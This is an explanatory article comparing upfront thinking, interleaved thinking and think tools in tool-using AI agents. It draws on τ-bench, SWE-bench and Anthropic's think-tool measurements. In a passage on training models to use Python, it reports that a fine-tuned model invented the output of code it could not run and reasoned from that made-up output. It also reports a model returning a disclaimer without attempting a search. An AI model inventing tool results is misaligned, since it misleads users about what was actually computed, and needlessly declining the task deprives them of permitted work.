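# Think tools, interleaved thinking and upfront thinking in tool-using AI agents

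## What are the three designs?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search a database, run code, edit a file or send a message. Recent models can also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers have to decide when an agent should do this. Three designs are common. With upfront thinking, the model reasons once, before its first action. With interleaved thinking, it can reason again each time a tool returns a result. A think tool is a function that only records a thought, and the model calls it like any other tool.

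On an easy task, the choice of design may make no difference. It matters when the agent learns something partway through a task that changes what it should do next.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot look anything up or change anything by itself, so the developer of an agent writes a program around it. The program sends the model a *context*, which is everything the model can read at that moment. This usually includes the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, and the conversation so far. The model responds with a message for the user or with a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and fills in its arguments. For a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the call and its result to the context, and sends the longer context back. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

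*Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), a worked example in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, implements this loop in a few lines of code. A user hosting an outdoor dinner in Paris asks whether to move it indoors. The model outputs a call to the weather function with the argument "Paris, France". The program runs the function, which returns 65 degrees and rain, and calls the model again with that result in the context. The model then recommends moving the dinner inside.

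A *step* is one call to the model together with the tool call or message it produces. A *turn* is everything the agent does between one user message and its next reply to the user. The dinner took two steps in one turn. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* also treats a whole loop of tool calls as a single assistant turn, but many papers use "turn" to mean a step.

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Reasoning tokens* are the ones a model writes to work something out, rather than as part of a tool call or message. Developers have trained many recent models to write reasoning tokens in a separate channel before the visible output. This is *native thinking*, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. Upfront and interleaved thinking are two ways of using native thinking, while a think tool also works with models that don't have it.

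### The order of reasoning, action and observation

Write $r$ for a stretch of reasoning, $a$ for an action (a tool call or a message) and $o$ for an observation, meaning the tool result that the program adds to the context. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the AI developer MiniMax, uses these letters to define interleaved thinking as the sequence

$$(r_1, a_1, o_1, r_2, a_2, o_2, \dots).$$

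Upfront thinking keeps the first stretch of reasoning and drops the rest:

$$(r_1, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots).$$

With a think tool there need not be any $r$ at all, because some of the actions are themselves thoughts. If the agent stops to think at its second step, the sequence is

$$(a_1, o_1, a_2^{\text{think}}, o_2, a_3, o_3, \dots),$$

where $o_2$ is empty or a bare acknowledgement. The thought takes up a step of its own, since the program has to answer the call before the model can go on.

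A model generates text in order, so its reasoning can use only what comes before it. In the upfront sequence, $r_1$ comes before every observation of the turn, while in the other two a thought can follow $o_1$ and use it. The second half of the Paris trace is an example. Before the call, the summary of Claude's thinking contained little more than a note to check the weather. After the result, Claude wrote in a new thinking block that the data covered only current conditions, with no forecast for the evening, and included that warning in its answer to the user. It could not have written that thought before the call, because nothing in the sequence yet showed what the function would leave out.

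The first $r$ in an interleaved sequence helps at later steps only if it is still in the context, and some programs delete it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* treats interleaved thinking with this deletion as a separate design, in which the model reasons at every step but has to rebuild its earlier conclusions each time. Programs that delete only native thinking keep thoughts written through a think tool, because those are recorded as ordinary tool calls.

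The other complication is that a step without reasoning tokens still involves computation. The model reads the whole context, including the newest result, before it writes the next call. It just has no room to work through that result in text first. Often it does not need any. Anthropic's documentation traces one question through both orders: what is the revenue from 150 units at $50 each, and how does it compare with the monthly average? Without interleaving, the model thinks once, calls a calculator, queries a database and answers that $7,500 is 44% above the average of $5,200. With interleaving, it thinks before each of these steps and gives the same answer. The plan was right from the start and neither result gave a reason to change it, so the extra thinking had nothing to correct. (The trace is an illustration, not a measurement.)

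The idea of reasoning between actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let a model choose at each step between acting on its environment and writing a free-form thought. A thought has no effect on the environment and returns no observation; it only adds text to the context for later steps. A think tool does nearly the same thing. ReAct used a model without further training and put a few worked examples in its prompt. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAct as the canonical control loop for agents that rely on prompting.

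Why ReAct worked is less settled. In the original paper, it beat a version without thoughts by about two points on both fact-finding tests (27.4 against 25.7 and 60.9 against 58.9). *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later varied parts of the method on AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, and concluded that performance depended on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the test problem, not on the interleaving. That finding concerns prompted models and may not apply to models trained to think between tool calls. It is still a good reason to want direct comparisons rather than infer from ReAct's popularity that the position of the reasoning helped.

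### One cancelled flight, three ways

Suppose a customer gives an airline's agent a user ID and reservation number and asks it to cancel a trip because their plans have changed. The rules come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. Customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they can cancel business-class bookings, but they can cancel economy and basic economy bookings only if they bought travel insurance that covers their reason. The cancellation tool does not check these rules, so if the agent calls it, it cancels the booking even when the rules forbid it.

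The paper includes a sample record of a business-class booking without insurance, made on 2 May, when the benchmark's current date is 15 May. The agent should cancel this booking on request. If the cabin were economy, the agent should refuse, because the customer has no insurance, and the insurance covers only health and weather reasons, not a change of plans. The customer's message doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the agent can't tell which applies until it opens the record.

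An agent with upfront thinking reasons after seeing the request and the policy but before seeing the record. At best, it can plan for both outcomes by deciding to look up the booking and, if the cabin is economy, check the date and the insurance before promising anything. It then calls the lookup tool and receives the record. At step 2, it has to produce its next output without reasoning further. If $r_1$ contained the conditional plan, the model only has to match the record against it. If $r_1$ was "find the booking, then cancel it", the easy continuation is to offer the cancellation, and the agent may well do so.

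The agent gets another chance here because the policy also requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes the database. That "yes" starts a new turn with a new thinking block, and the agent now has the record in its context. It can still stop before the harmful call, though it has already told the customer that the cancellation is possible. An agent that skips the confirmation cancels the booking at step 2 with no further reasoning.

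With interleaved thinking, $r_1$ can be as short as "look up the booking". The important reasoning is in $r_2$, which the model writes after it has read the record. There it concludes that the booking is not eligible because it is economy, has no insurance, is thirteen days old, and the customer's reason is a change of plans. The agent refuses in the same step, without first making the customer a wrong promise.

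An agent with a think tool looks up the booking at step 1, calls the tool at step 2 with much the same text as $r_2$, and refuses at step 3. The thought is based on the same information as $r_2$. This works only if the model calls the tool, which it may not do when a record looks routine. Interleaved thinking has a weaker form of the same problem, because a model that can think between calls may also skip doing so.

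### The two benchmarks that recur

Much of the evidence on think tools comes from *τ-bench* (the Greek letter stands for tool, agent and user). In each task, the agent serves a simulated customer, played by a second language model with a hidden script. The agent must follow a written policy and can read and change a database only through tools. The retail domain has 115 tasks, in which the agent cancels, changes, returns or exchanges orders, and the airline domain has 50, in which it books, changes or cancels flights or arranges refunds.

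At the end of the conversation, a script compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but policy allows only the return or the exchange. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the bottle's return, with the refund going to the right credit card, and if its replies include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it scores zero. An agent that cancels the economy booking in the example above therefore fails, however well it handled the rest of the conversation.

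Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent still passes the grading if it makes the right change without first asking for confirmation. The simulated customers also make mistakes. When the team read 40 failed retail conversations, they attributed 4 to typos or ambiguities in the customer's script, which they then fixed.

The position of reasoning should matter most in the airline domain, because its rules are harder to guess from common sense than the retail rules. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the agent's instructions, the success rate of GPT-4o, the best model they tried in 2024, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in airline but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail. The airline domain is also smaller, with 50 tasks. Each task is worth two percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two designs can come down to one or two conversations.

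A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer can also call tools, just as someone calling technical support may have to restart the router. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for such conversations, reports that the domain has 114 tasks.

*SWE-bench* (2023) tests programming with 2,294 problems that people reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, drawn from 12 widely used Python projects. The agent receives the problem description and the project's code and has to edit the code to fix the problem. The edited project must then pass tests associated with that problem. The agent has no customer to talk to, so it typically works in one long turn, opening files, making changes and sometimes running the code. It learns most of what it needs to know from tool results.

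Many experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of SWE-bench that OpenAI produced with the benchmark's creators. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), the original had vague problem descriptions, complicated set-up requirements and overly specific tests. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

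An airline does not want an agent that applies its fare rules three times out of four. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that $k$ independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent tries a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

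If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials of a task, the formula for $k = 1$ gives the ordinary success rate, 6/8 = 0.75. For $k = 2$, it gives the fraction of pairs of trials in which both succeeded. This is true of 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. Squaring 0.75 would give 0.56, which is slightly too high, because the square of an observed rate overestimates the square of the true rate on average.

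Programming research more often uses pass@k, the chance that *at least one* of $k$ attempts succeeds. For the same eight trials, pass@2 is 27/28, or about 0.96. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises while the other measure falls, and their symbols are easy to confuse.

Pass^k helps distinguish an unreliable agent from one with a gap in its abilities, even when their averages are the same. Suppose two agents each try four tasks eight times. The unreliable agent succeeds 6 times out of 8 on every task, so its average is 0.75 and its pass^2 is 0.54. The other always succeeds on three tasks and always fails on the fourth, so its average and its pass^2 are both 0.75. GPT-4o in 2024 looked much like the unreliable agent, with a retail average above 60% and a pass^8 below 25%. Yao and colleagues had set the randomness of the agent's output to zero, so most of the variation presumably came from customers wording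 the same request differently.

### What the model has to have learned

Upfront and interleaved thinking both need a model trained to think natively. Ordinary reasoning data keeps all the reasoning in one continuous block, so interleaving also needs training examples in which thinking alternates with tool calls and their results. MiniMax built such examples for its M2 models, kept those in which the task succeeded, and fine-tuned on them before starting reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

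A think tool needs only a model that can call tools. The developer adds one function definition, perhaps with some instructions on when to use it. The model may not use it well, however. Yao and colleagues saw no improvement from a "think" function in their 2024 experiments and suspected that the models lacked training in that kind of reasoning. Anthropic later reported gains from the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same benchmark.

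| Design | When reasoning happens | What it can see | Is special training needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront thinking | Once, at the start of the turn | The instructions, earlier turns and the new user message, but no tool results from the current turn | Yes, in native thinking |
| Think tool | Whenever the model calls the tool | Everything in the context, including tool results so far | No, though it may affect how well the model uses the tool |
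| Interleaved thinking | At the start of the turn and between tool calls | Everything in the context, including tool results so far, and earlier reasoning if the program keeps it | Yes, in native thinking that resumes after tool results |

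## What does a single block of thinking before acting do for an agent?

A block of thinking at the start of a turn lets an agent work out what the user wants, choose its tools and plan for some of the results they might return. It works best when the request already contains the facts the plan depends on, because the agent hasn't seen any tool results yet. The agent can also reason its way to an answer that it should have looked up or computed with a tool.

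### Upfront thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could think only upfront when it used tools. Developers turned on extended thinking and set a budget of at least 1,024 tokens. Anthropic described the budget as a target rather than a strict limit, and said Claude might not use all of a large budget. It advised developers to start at the minimum and increase the budget gradually, since the benefit could level off and thinking tokens cost money.

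When Claude used tools, it wrote one thinking block before its first tool request and did not think again until the user sent a message that was not a tool result. This rule excludes tool results because Anthropic's interface delivers them inside user messages, so each result would otherwise start a new block.

In Albert's worked example for this model, a user asks for the weather in London and the latest technology news. In its one thinking block, Claude splits the request into those two parts and checks which tools are available. Claude then calls the weather tool, receives "cloudy", calls the news tool, receives three headlines and writes the answer, without a second thinking block like the one in the Paris dinner trace.

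The first block still matters at later steps because the program has to send it back unchanged with each tool result. When Albert left it out, the interface rejected the request. Anthropic says a tool call pauses a response that Claude is still writing, so Claude needs the reasoning that led to the call to continue. Claude could therefore reread its plan after a tool result but had nowhere to write a revision. At the user's next message, the interface dropped the old thinking, and Claude planned again from the visible conversation and the tool results.

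### What a plan can cover

The two lookups in the London example are independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made them one after the other, but it could have requested both in one parallel batch. Interleaved thinking has no advantage in choosing the calls for such a batch, because the agent has exactly the same text to work from in both designs. The designs can differ only when the agent has to interpret the results. There is little to interpret if the user just wants the temperature and the headlines, and the same is true of most single calls.

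A chain of dependent calls is harder to plan. If an agent has to make three lookups, each with two outcomes that matter, a complete plan has to cover eight combinations of results. The model can shorten the plan with general rules, such as checking the insurance on any economy booking, but it can only write rules for outcomes it has thought of. The plan may not cover a record with a missing field or a tool that returns an error.

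At the other extreme, the user states the problem in full, as with a mathematics question, so the model has all the information it needs for one long block of reasoning. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that lets us compare both kinds of task. They switched thinking on and off in Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it without tools, with tools that it called directly, and as an *orchestrator*, a model that plans the work and delegates it to other agents. These sub-agents searched the web, ran code and read files.

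The five tests were AIME (60 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions), GAIA (165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which need the web or an attached file), MuSiQue (200 questions that combine facts from several documents) and HLE (200 very hard questions from many academic fields). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with thinking off and then with it on.

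| Qwen3-8B set-up | AIME | GPQA | GAIA | MuSiQue | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 18.3 → 36.7 | 44.9 → 50.0 | 4.8 → 8.5 | 4.0 → 6.0 | 3.0 → 1.5 |
| Calls tools directly | 20.0 → 40.0 | 39.9 → 45.5 | 15.2 → 21.8 | 10.5 → 13.0 | 4.0 → 3.0 |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | 20.0 → 55.0 | 42.4 → 58.6 | 12.7 → 23.0 | 11.0 → 14.0 | 4.5 → 4.0 |

The first row is the closest to a test of a single block, because a model without tools has no results to think between. On AIME, thinking doubled the number of solved problems from 11 to 22, while direct access to tools without thinking added only one. On GAIA it was the other way round. Thinking alone raised the score from 8 questions to 14, and tools alone raised it to 25. That is about what one would expect if reasoning helps with problems whose facts are all present and can't make up for facts that are missing. (The changes on HLE amount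 to three questions or fewer and probably mean nothing.)

The third row has the largest gains, but it is not a test of upfront thinking. Żywot and colleagues report in an appendix that the orchestrator wrote a planning trace before each action, which is closer to interleaved thinking. But with thinking on, the orchestrator averaged only 2.0 steps and 1.1 tool calls per question, compared with 3.6 and 2.7 with it off. A typical run had one thought before its only tool call and another before the answer, so the first thought still determined most of what the agent did.

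### Reasoning in place of acting

Żywot and colleagues also looked for questions that the orchestrator got right without thinking and wrong with it. They describe three ways this happened:

- On a computational problem, the orchestrator worked through the calculation in its own reasoning, reached a confident wrong answer and never called the code tool. Without thinking, it called the tool and got the answer right.
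- On a search question, the reasoning settled on a likely answer to part of the problem, and the orchestrator wrote a query to confirm that guess. Without thinking, it sent a neutral query and found the answer in one call.
- On a question about a particular version of an online document, the orchestrator reasoned that it could not reach the document and returned a disclaimer without searching. The question asked for a single word.

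The second and third failures come from thinking early. In both, the model formed a belief about the outside world when it could have checked. Interleaved thinking does not prevent this, because an interleaved agent also thinks before its first action, and this orchestrator could think before every action. Interleaving does give an agent some chance to recover from a bad query, because it can consider the poor results before acting again. An agent that gives up before its first search has no results to consider, so it does not get that chance.

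Thinking itself, rather than its timing, led the model to skip the calculation. The model had the whole problem from the start, but it worked in text instead of using code, which is more reliable. A model could make the same mistake as easily at the tenth step of a task as at the first. Developers could not prevent it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet by requiring a tool call, because Anthropic did not allow forced tool use with extended thinking.

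These are individual cases, and Żywot and colleagues do not report how often each failure occurred. On most of the tests, thinking corrected far more answers than it made wrong. It also prevented some pointless tool calls. When asked about a line in an online video, the orchestrator without thinking kept calling a video-analysis tool that did not exist until it had used up its 15 steps. With thinking, it found the line with one web search. A drop in tool calls can therefore be good or bad, depending on which calls are dropped.

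Thinking can also lead an agent to act too much. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only GAIA, describes a question about the 1928 Olympics that called for a three-letter country code. With thinking on in every component, the agent made six searches and nine calls to a "Mind-Map" tool, many of them repeats, and then returned something like a heading. Żywot and colleagues attribute this to sub-agents that thought before replying and sent back long, formatted notes when the planner needed one fact.

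### Models that almost never call the tool

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger case of models reasoning instead of acting. Qwen3 models were given a Python tool and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. The 4-billion-parameter thinking model averaged 0.07 tool calls per attempt, about one every 14 attempts, and the 30-billion-parameter thinking model averaged 0.00 after rounding.

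When the larger model did use Python, the call could come too late to help. In one counting problem, it reasoned in text until it reached 2420/32, which is 75.625. A count has to be a whole number, so the reasoning already contained a mistake. The model then made its only tool call, with code that repeated the same mistaken assumptions and rounded the result down, and answered 75. The correct answer was 88.

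Merely having the tool also seemed to hurt accuracy, which fell from 54.3% to 50.3% for the 4B model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the 30B model. The 30B model's non-thinking version, which made 1.38 calls per attempt, lost even more, falling from 51.3% to 39.5%. These figures don't support Cheng and colleagues' interpretation that tools easily disrupt the reasoning of thinking models but not that of ordinary ones. Bad tool results can't explain the 30B thinking model's loss, since it received almost none. The added tool instructions alone may have lowered accuracy in both kinds of model, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

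Cheng and colleagues changed this behaviour through training. They first fine-tuned the models on solutions written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that tends to run many short pieces of code and build on the results. They chose problems that this teacher solved much more often with Python than without. After this training, the 4B model made 29.3 calls per attempt. It made only 1.2 when the teacher was MiniMax-M2.7, which writes longer programs and runs them less often.

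Early in the fine-tuning of the 30B model, tool use rose sharply while accuracy fell, apparently because the model learned to imitate tool calls before it learned when they were useful. Training only on solutions with code also reduced the 4B model's accuracy without a tool from 54.3% to 34.1%. In one attempt, it wrote Python code it couldn't run, made up the output and based its reasoning on that output. Adding text-only solutions to the training data brought accuracy without a tool back up to 49.0%.

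The last stage was reinforcement learning on 4,325 difficult problems. Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct final answers and gave no bonus for calling Python, because they expected hard enough problems to make the tool worth using. With Python, the finished 4B and 30B models scored 71.3% and 82.5% on BeyondAIME. Without it, they scored 58.5% and 71.0%, which was also better than before training.

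So the original Qwen3 models avoided Python mainly out of learned habit, rather than because of where their thinking was placed. They could have paused their reasoning to run code but almost never did. Like the skipped calculation in the small-agents study, this failure came from thinking itself. The training that fixed it kept the thinking and taught the models when to use the tool.

### The overthinking study and newer models

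The idea that reasoning can take the place of action became well known through an earlier study of software agents, *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025). Cuadron, Li and colleagues ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and defined overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They looked for three patterns: planning endlessly with little progress, issuing several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, and quitting because of an untested prediction.

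Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 10, without being told whether the fix had worked. To check the scores, four human experts rated 20 of the records, and Cuadron and colleagues report a strong correlation between the experts' scores and the model's. Models with higher average scores fixed fewer problems. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper's text calls the difference "nearly three times".

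The overthinking score has a misleading name, because it does not measure how much a model thinks. OpenAI's o1 kept its reasoning hidden, so the judge could score only its visible behaviour. When Cuadron and colleagues raised o1's reasoning effort from low to high, its overthinking score fell from 2.8 to 2.4, and the share of problems it fixed rose from 21.0% to 29.1%. The score also correlates with failure partly because it counts behaviours, such as quitting early or acting without waiting for results, that already show an agent is doing badly.

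The score did carry some information. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower score, the success rate rose from 21.0% to 27.3%. But a judge could produce much of that gain just by spotting abandoned attempts, whatever caused the agent to abandon them.

Changing how the model called its tools had an even larger effect. With o1 at high effort, switching from tool calls written as ordinary text to the model's native function-calling format raised the success rate from 29.1% to 47.7% and cut the overthinking score from 2.4 to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains the improvement, because it added only five points on a separate test of function calling. Still, some of the apparent overthinking evidently came from trouble with the interface. The agent loop also called the model again after every action, so the study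 provides little evidence about whether thinking once is worse than thinking repeatedly.

Newer coding models do much better than o1 when given plenty of reasoning. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort. With a simple agent program, they fixed between 67% and 77% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so high effort does not stop current models from acting. The experiment cannot show whether high effort helps them, because it has no low-effort runs for comparison and the models differ from o1 in many other ways.

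*Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) tested three small models in one agent program and found that they reasoned too much on some tasks and too little on others. On GAIA, Phi-4-reasoning hit its token limit on 164 of 165 questions and answered about 12% of those correctly. Qwen3.5-4B hit the limit on 75 questions and got 13% of them right, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, hit it on only 10. Moving the thinking to a later step would not have given Phi-4-reasoning more tokens to finish.

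## How does the think tool work, and what did Anthropic measure?

A think tool lets a model reason after another tool returns a result, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do with its native thinking. Anthropic described the tool in a March 2025 engineering article, *The "think" tool*, and reported tests on τ-bench and SWE-bench. Claude completed far more of τ-bench's airline tasks when it had the tool and instructions on how to use it. The tool alone helped much less, and the tests do not separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

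### The tool definition

The think tool's definition, which the model reads as part of its context, has three fields:

- `name` is "think", which is what the model writes to call the tool.
- `description` covers what the tool does and when to use it. It warns that the tool fetches no new information and does not change the database, and only adds the thought to a log. It recommends the tool for complex reasoning or when the model needs "some cache memory".
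- `input_schema` lists the arguments. There is only one, a required piece of text called `thought`, with the description "A thought to think about."

The definition sets no length or format for the thought, so the model can write one line or a long analysis. The warning that the tool will not obtain new information is presumably there because models normally call tools to get something back. Without it, a model might ask the tool a question and expect an answer. The phrase about cache memory suggests that the model can also use the tool to write down a running total or a list of remaining tasks for later steps.

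This version is for customer service. For SWE-bench, Anthropic changed the description to refer to the code repository instead of the database, and added two examples that also give some advice on how to program. If the agent has found the source of a bug, it should brainstorm several different fixes and assess which would be simplest and most effective. If it has received test results, it should brainstorm ways to fix the failing tests.

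### What happens in a call

In the cancelled-flight example, the agent calls `think` after looking up the economy booking. The call's argument might be: "Economy, no insurance, booked on 2 May, today is 15 May. The customer's plans changed. No cancellation rule applies, so I should refuse."

The program receives this call just as it would receive a request to cancel the flight, but it has nothing to run, so it returns an empty result or a fixed acknowledgement. The model then writes the refusal, which is all the customer sees.

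The acknowledgement has no useful content, so the only new information in the context is the tool call's argument, which the model wrote itself. The thought stays in the context after the turn ends. If the customer next asks to change the flight instead, the agent can still read what it concluded about the fare and the insurance. In contrast, the interface would have dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet's native thinking by then.

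### Why a tool that does nothing can change behaviour

Willison (2025) writes in *The "think" tool*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, that the tool "does nothing at all." He argues that the model has already learned when to call tools, and that the think tool uses this training to make it stop and add more thoughts to the context.

Without the think tool, a customer-service agent that has just read a record will normally either call another tool or reply to the customer. Neither step suits a long check of the rules, and doing the check in a reply would end the turn and make the customer read the agent's deliberations. The think tool gives the agent a third option, with a description of its purpose. The written thought becomes part of the context, so the model's next output depends on it. A conclusion such as "no cancellation rule applies" makes a refusal much more likely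 than the raw record does, because the model no longer has to combine the fare, date, insurance and reason while writing the reply.

An agent can also reason between calls without the think tool, by writing ordinary text before a tool call. In an earlier SWE-bench set-up, Anthropic labelled this text "THOUGHT" in its logs. A think tool adds less for an agent that already reasons well in ordinary text.

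The think tool may also change an agent's behaviour without being called, because its definition is in the context at every step. Cheng and colleagues' 30B thinking model almost never called Python, yet its accuracy fell by eight points when they gave it that tool. Anthropic tells developers that adding the think tool has little downside and doesn't change external behaviour unless Claude decides to use it. This is true of the program, which does nothing until a call arrives, but it may not hold for the model. Anthropic doesn't report how often the agent called the tool or whether the conversations with calls were the ones that improved, which makes it hard to tell whether the thoughts themselves help.

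### From τ-bench to Claude Code

The tool comes from τ-bench's standard set of tools. Yao and colleagues saw no benefit from it in 2024. Anthropic used the tool when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a month before the article. The launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, claimed state-of-the-art results on τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified.

Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* reports that Claude's τ-bench scores at launch were 81.2% in retail and 58.4% in airline, and that Claude had a "planning" tool that encouraged it to write down its thoughts. The March article gives the same scores for the think tool in retail and for the think tool with extra instructions in airline, so they almost certainly come from the same set-ups. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news report on the launch, described the 81.2% as a score "without extended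 thinking", which is correct but could suggest that Claude had no help. It compared this with 73.5% for OpenAI's o1. Claude would still have been ahead in retail without the tool, at 78.3%. The difference from the launch score is much larger in airline, where Claude scored 33.2% without the tool and the extra instructions.

Claude Code, the programming agent that Anthropic released alongside the model, also had a think tool in an early version. *ThinkTool (Think)*, which reproduces the code, includes a comment describing it as a no-op inspired by τ-bench. When Claude called the tool, the program returned "Your thought has been logged." It displayed the thought to the user, recorded its length for Anthropic's statistics and did not ask for permission, since the tool could not change any files. The tool's description kept the two SWE-bench examples and added planning a large restructuring of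 code, designing a feature and organising hypotheses about a difficult bug. The tool was off by default and became available only if someone set an option on the user's computer and Anthropic had also enabled it remotely.

### The March 2025 experiment

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both domains of τ-bench. The baseline had neither the think tool nor extended thinking. A second set-up had extended thinking only, and a third had the think tool only. In airline, Anthropic also tested the think tool with what it calls an optimised prompt, a set of instructions and examples for using the tool. These are the pass^k scores that Anthropic published for the 50 airline tasks:

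| Airline | Baseline | Extended thinking | Think tool | Think tool + optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.332 | 0.412 | 0.404 | 0.584 |
| k = 2 | 0.206 | 0.290 | 0.254 | 0.444 |
| k = 3 | 0.148 | 0.232 | 0.186 | 0.384 |
| k = 4 | 0.116 | 0.192 | 0.140 | 0.356 |
| k = 5 | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.340 |

For the 115 retail tasks, the scores were:

| Retail | Baseline | Extended thinking | Think tool |
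|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.812 |
| k = 2 | 0.695 | 0.681 | 0.735 |
| k = 3 | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.685 |
| k = 4 | 0.607 | 0.581 | 0.650 |
| k = 5 | 0.583 | 0.548 | 0.626 |

Anthropic's text gives different airline figures from its table. In the text, the think tool with the optimised prompt scores 0.570 and the baseline 0.370, a relative gain of 54%. In the table, the same two set-ups score 0.584 and 0.332, a relative gain of 76%. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The 54% figure spread, for example through a report in The Decoder. The gain is 20 percentage points in the text and 25 in the table, so the think tool set-up clearly scored higher than the baseline, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the gain.

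### How many tasks changed

Anthropic does not say how many times it ran each task, but one can work it out from the airline table. If there were five trials, pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent completed all five times. With 50 tasks, that share has to be a multiple of 0.02, as all four values in the last row are.

The remaining rows then give the full distribution. At $k = 4$, a task with five successes counts as 1, and a task with four successes counts as 1/5, because only one of its five possible groups of four trials is all successes. The baseline's 0.116 corresponds to $0.116 \times 50 = 5.8$ tasks. Five tasks had five successes, so the other 0.8 comes from four tasks with four successes. Repeating this down to $k = 1$ gives whole numbers of tasks for every set-up, which would be very unlikely if Anthropic had used a different number of trials.

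| Number of airline tasks with | 0 successes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tool + optimised prompt | 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Think tool | 13 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Extended thinking | 16 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Baseline | 20 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

(Neither 0.570 nor 0.370 is a possible average over five trials of 50 tasks. Unless Anthropic rounded them to two decimal places and then added a zero, the figures in the text come from some other set of runs.)

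In the airline domain, the think tool without the optimised prompt reduced the number of tasks that Claude never completed from 20 to 13. But Claude completed only five tasks every time, the same number as without the tool, so the tool's lead over the baseline shrinks from 7.2 points at $k = 1$ to nothing at $k = 5$. Extended thinking kept more of its lead, which was 8 points at $k = 1$ and 6 at $k = 5$. Anthropic writes that the improvements from thinking were maintained up to $k = 5$ and takes this as evidence of better consistency. That is true of the airline agent with the optimised prompt, whose lead was 25 points at $k = 1$ and 24 at $k = 5$, and of retail, where the lead grew from 2.9 points to 4.3, but not of the unprompted tool in airline.

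Some of these differences are small enough to be luck. Anthropic gives no margins of error, but we can use the distribution to estimate roughly how much the scores would vary if it reran the same 50 tasks. The standard error of the difference between the unprompted tool and the baseline is about 3.3 points, so the 7.2-point gain is a little over two standard errors. The gain is probably real for these tasks, but it could easily be much larger or smaller on a different set. The prompt added 18 points, which is more than five standard errors. Extended thinking and the unprompted tool differ by 0.8 points, or two conversations out of 250, which is too little to show which is better.

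The retail scores are also consistent with five trials per task, or 575 conversations for each set-up. The think tool's 2.9-point gain amounts to 17 more successful conversations. The gain is less than two standard errors, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the airline gain.

Extended thinking scored slightly below the baseline in retail, at 77.0% against 78.3%. The difference is seven conversations out of 575, well within the noise, so it doesn't show that upfront thinking harms customer-service agents. The think tool's 4.2-point lead over extended thinking is less likely to be noise, at about two and a half standard errors.

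In a τ-bench conversation, "upfront" extended thinking also happens more than once, because each customer message starts a new turn. An agent that asked for a user ID, proposed a change and waited for confirmation would have thought at least three times. Anthropic therefore compared thinking at the start of every turn with thinking whenever the model chose to call the tool. It does not give the thinking budget it used or report any set-up that combined extended thinking with the tool.

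### The optimised prompt

The optimised prompt instructs Claude to use the think tool as a scratchpad after it receives tool results and before it acts or replies. There, Claude should list the rules that apply to the request and check that it has all the information it needs, that the planned action complies with the policy, and that the tool results are correct. The prompt also includes two worked examples.

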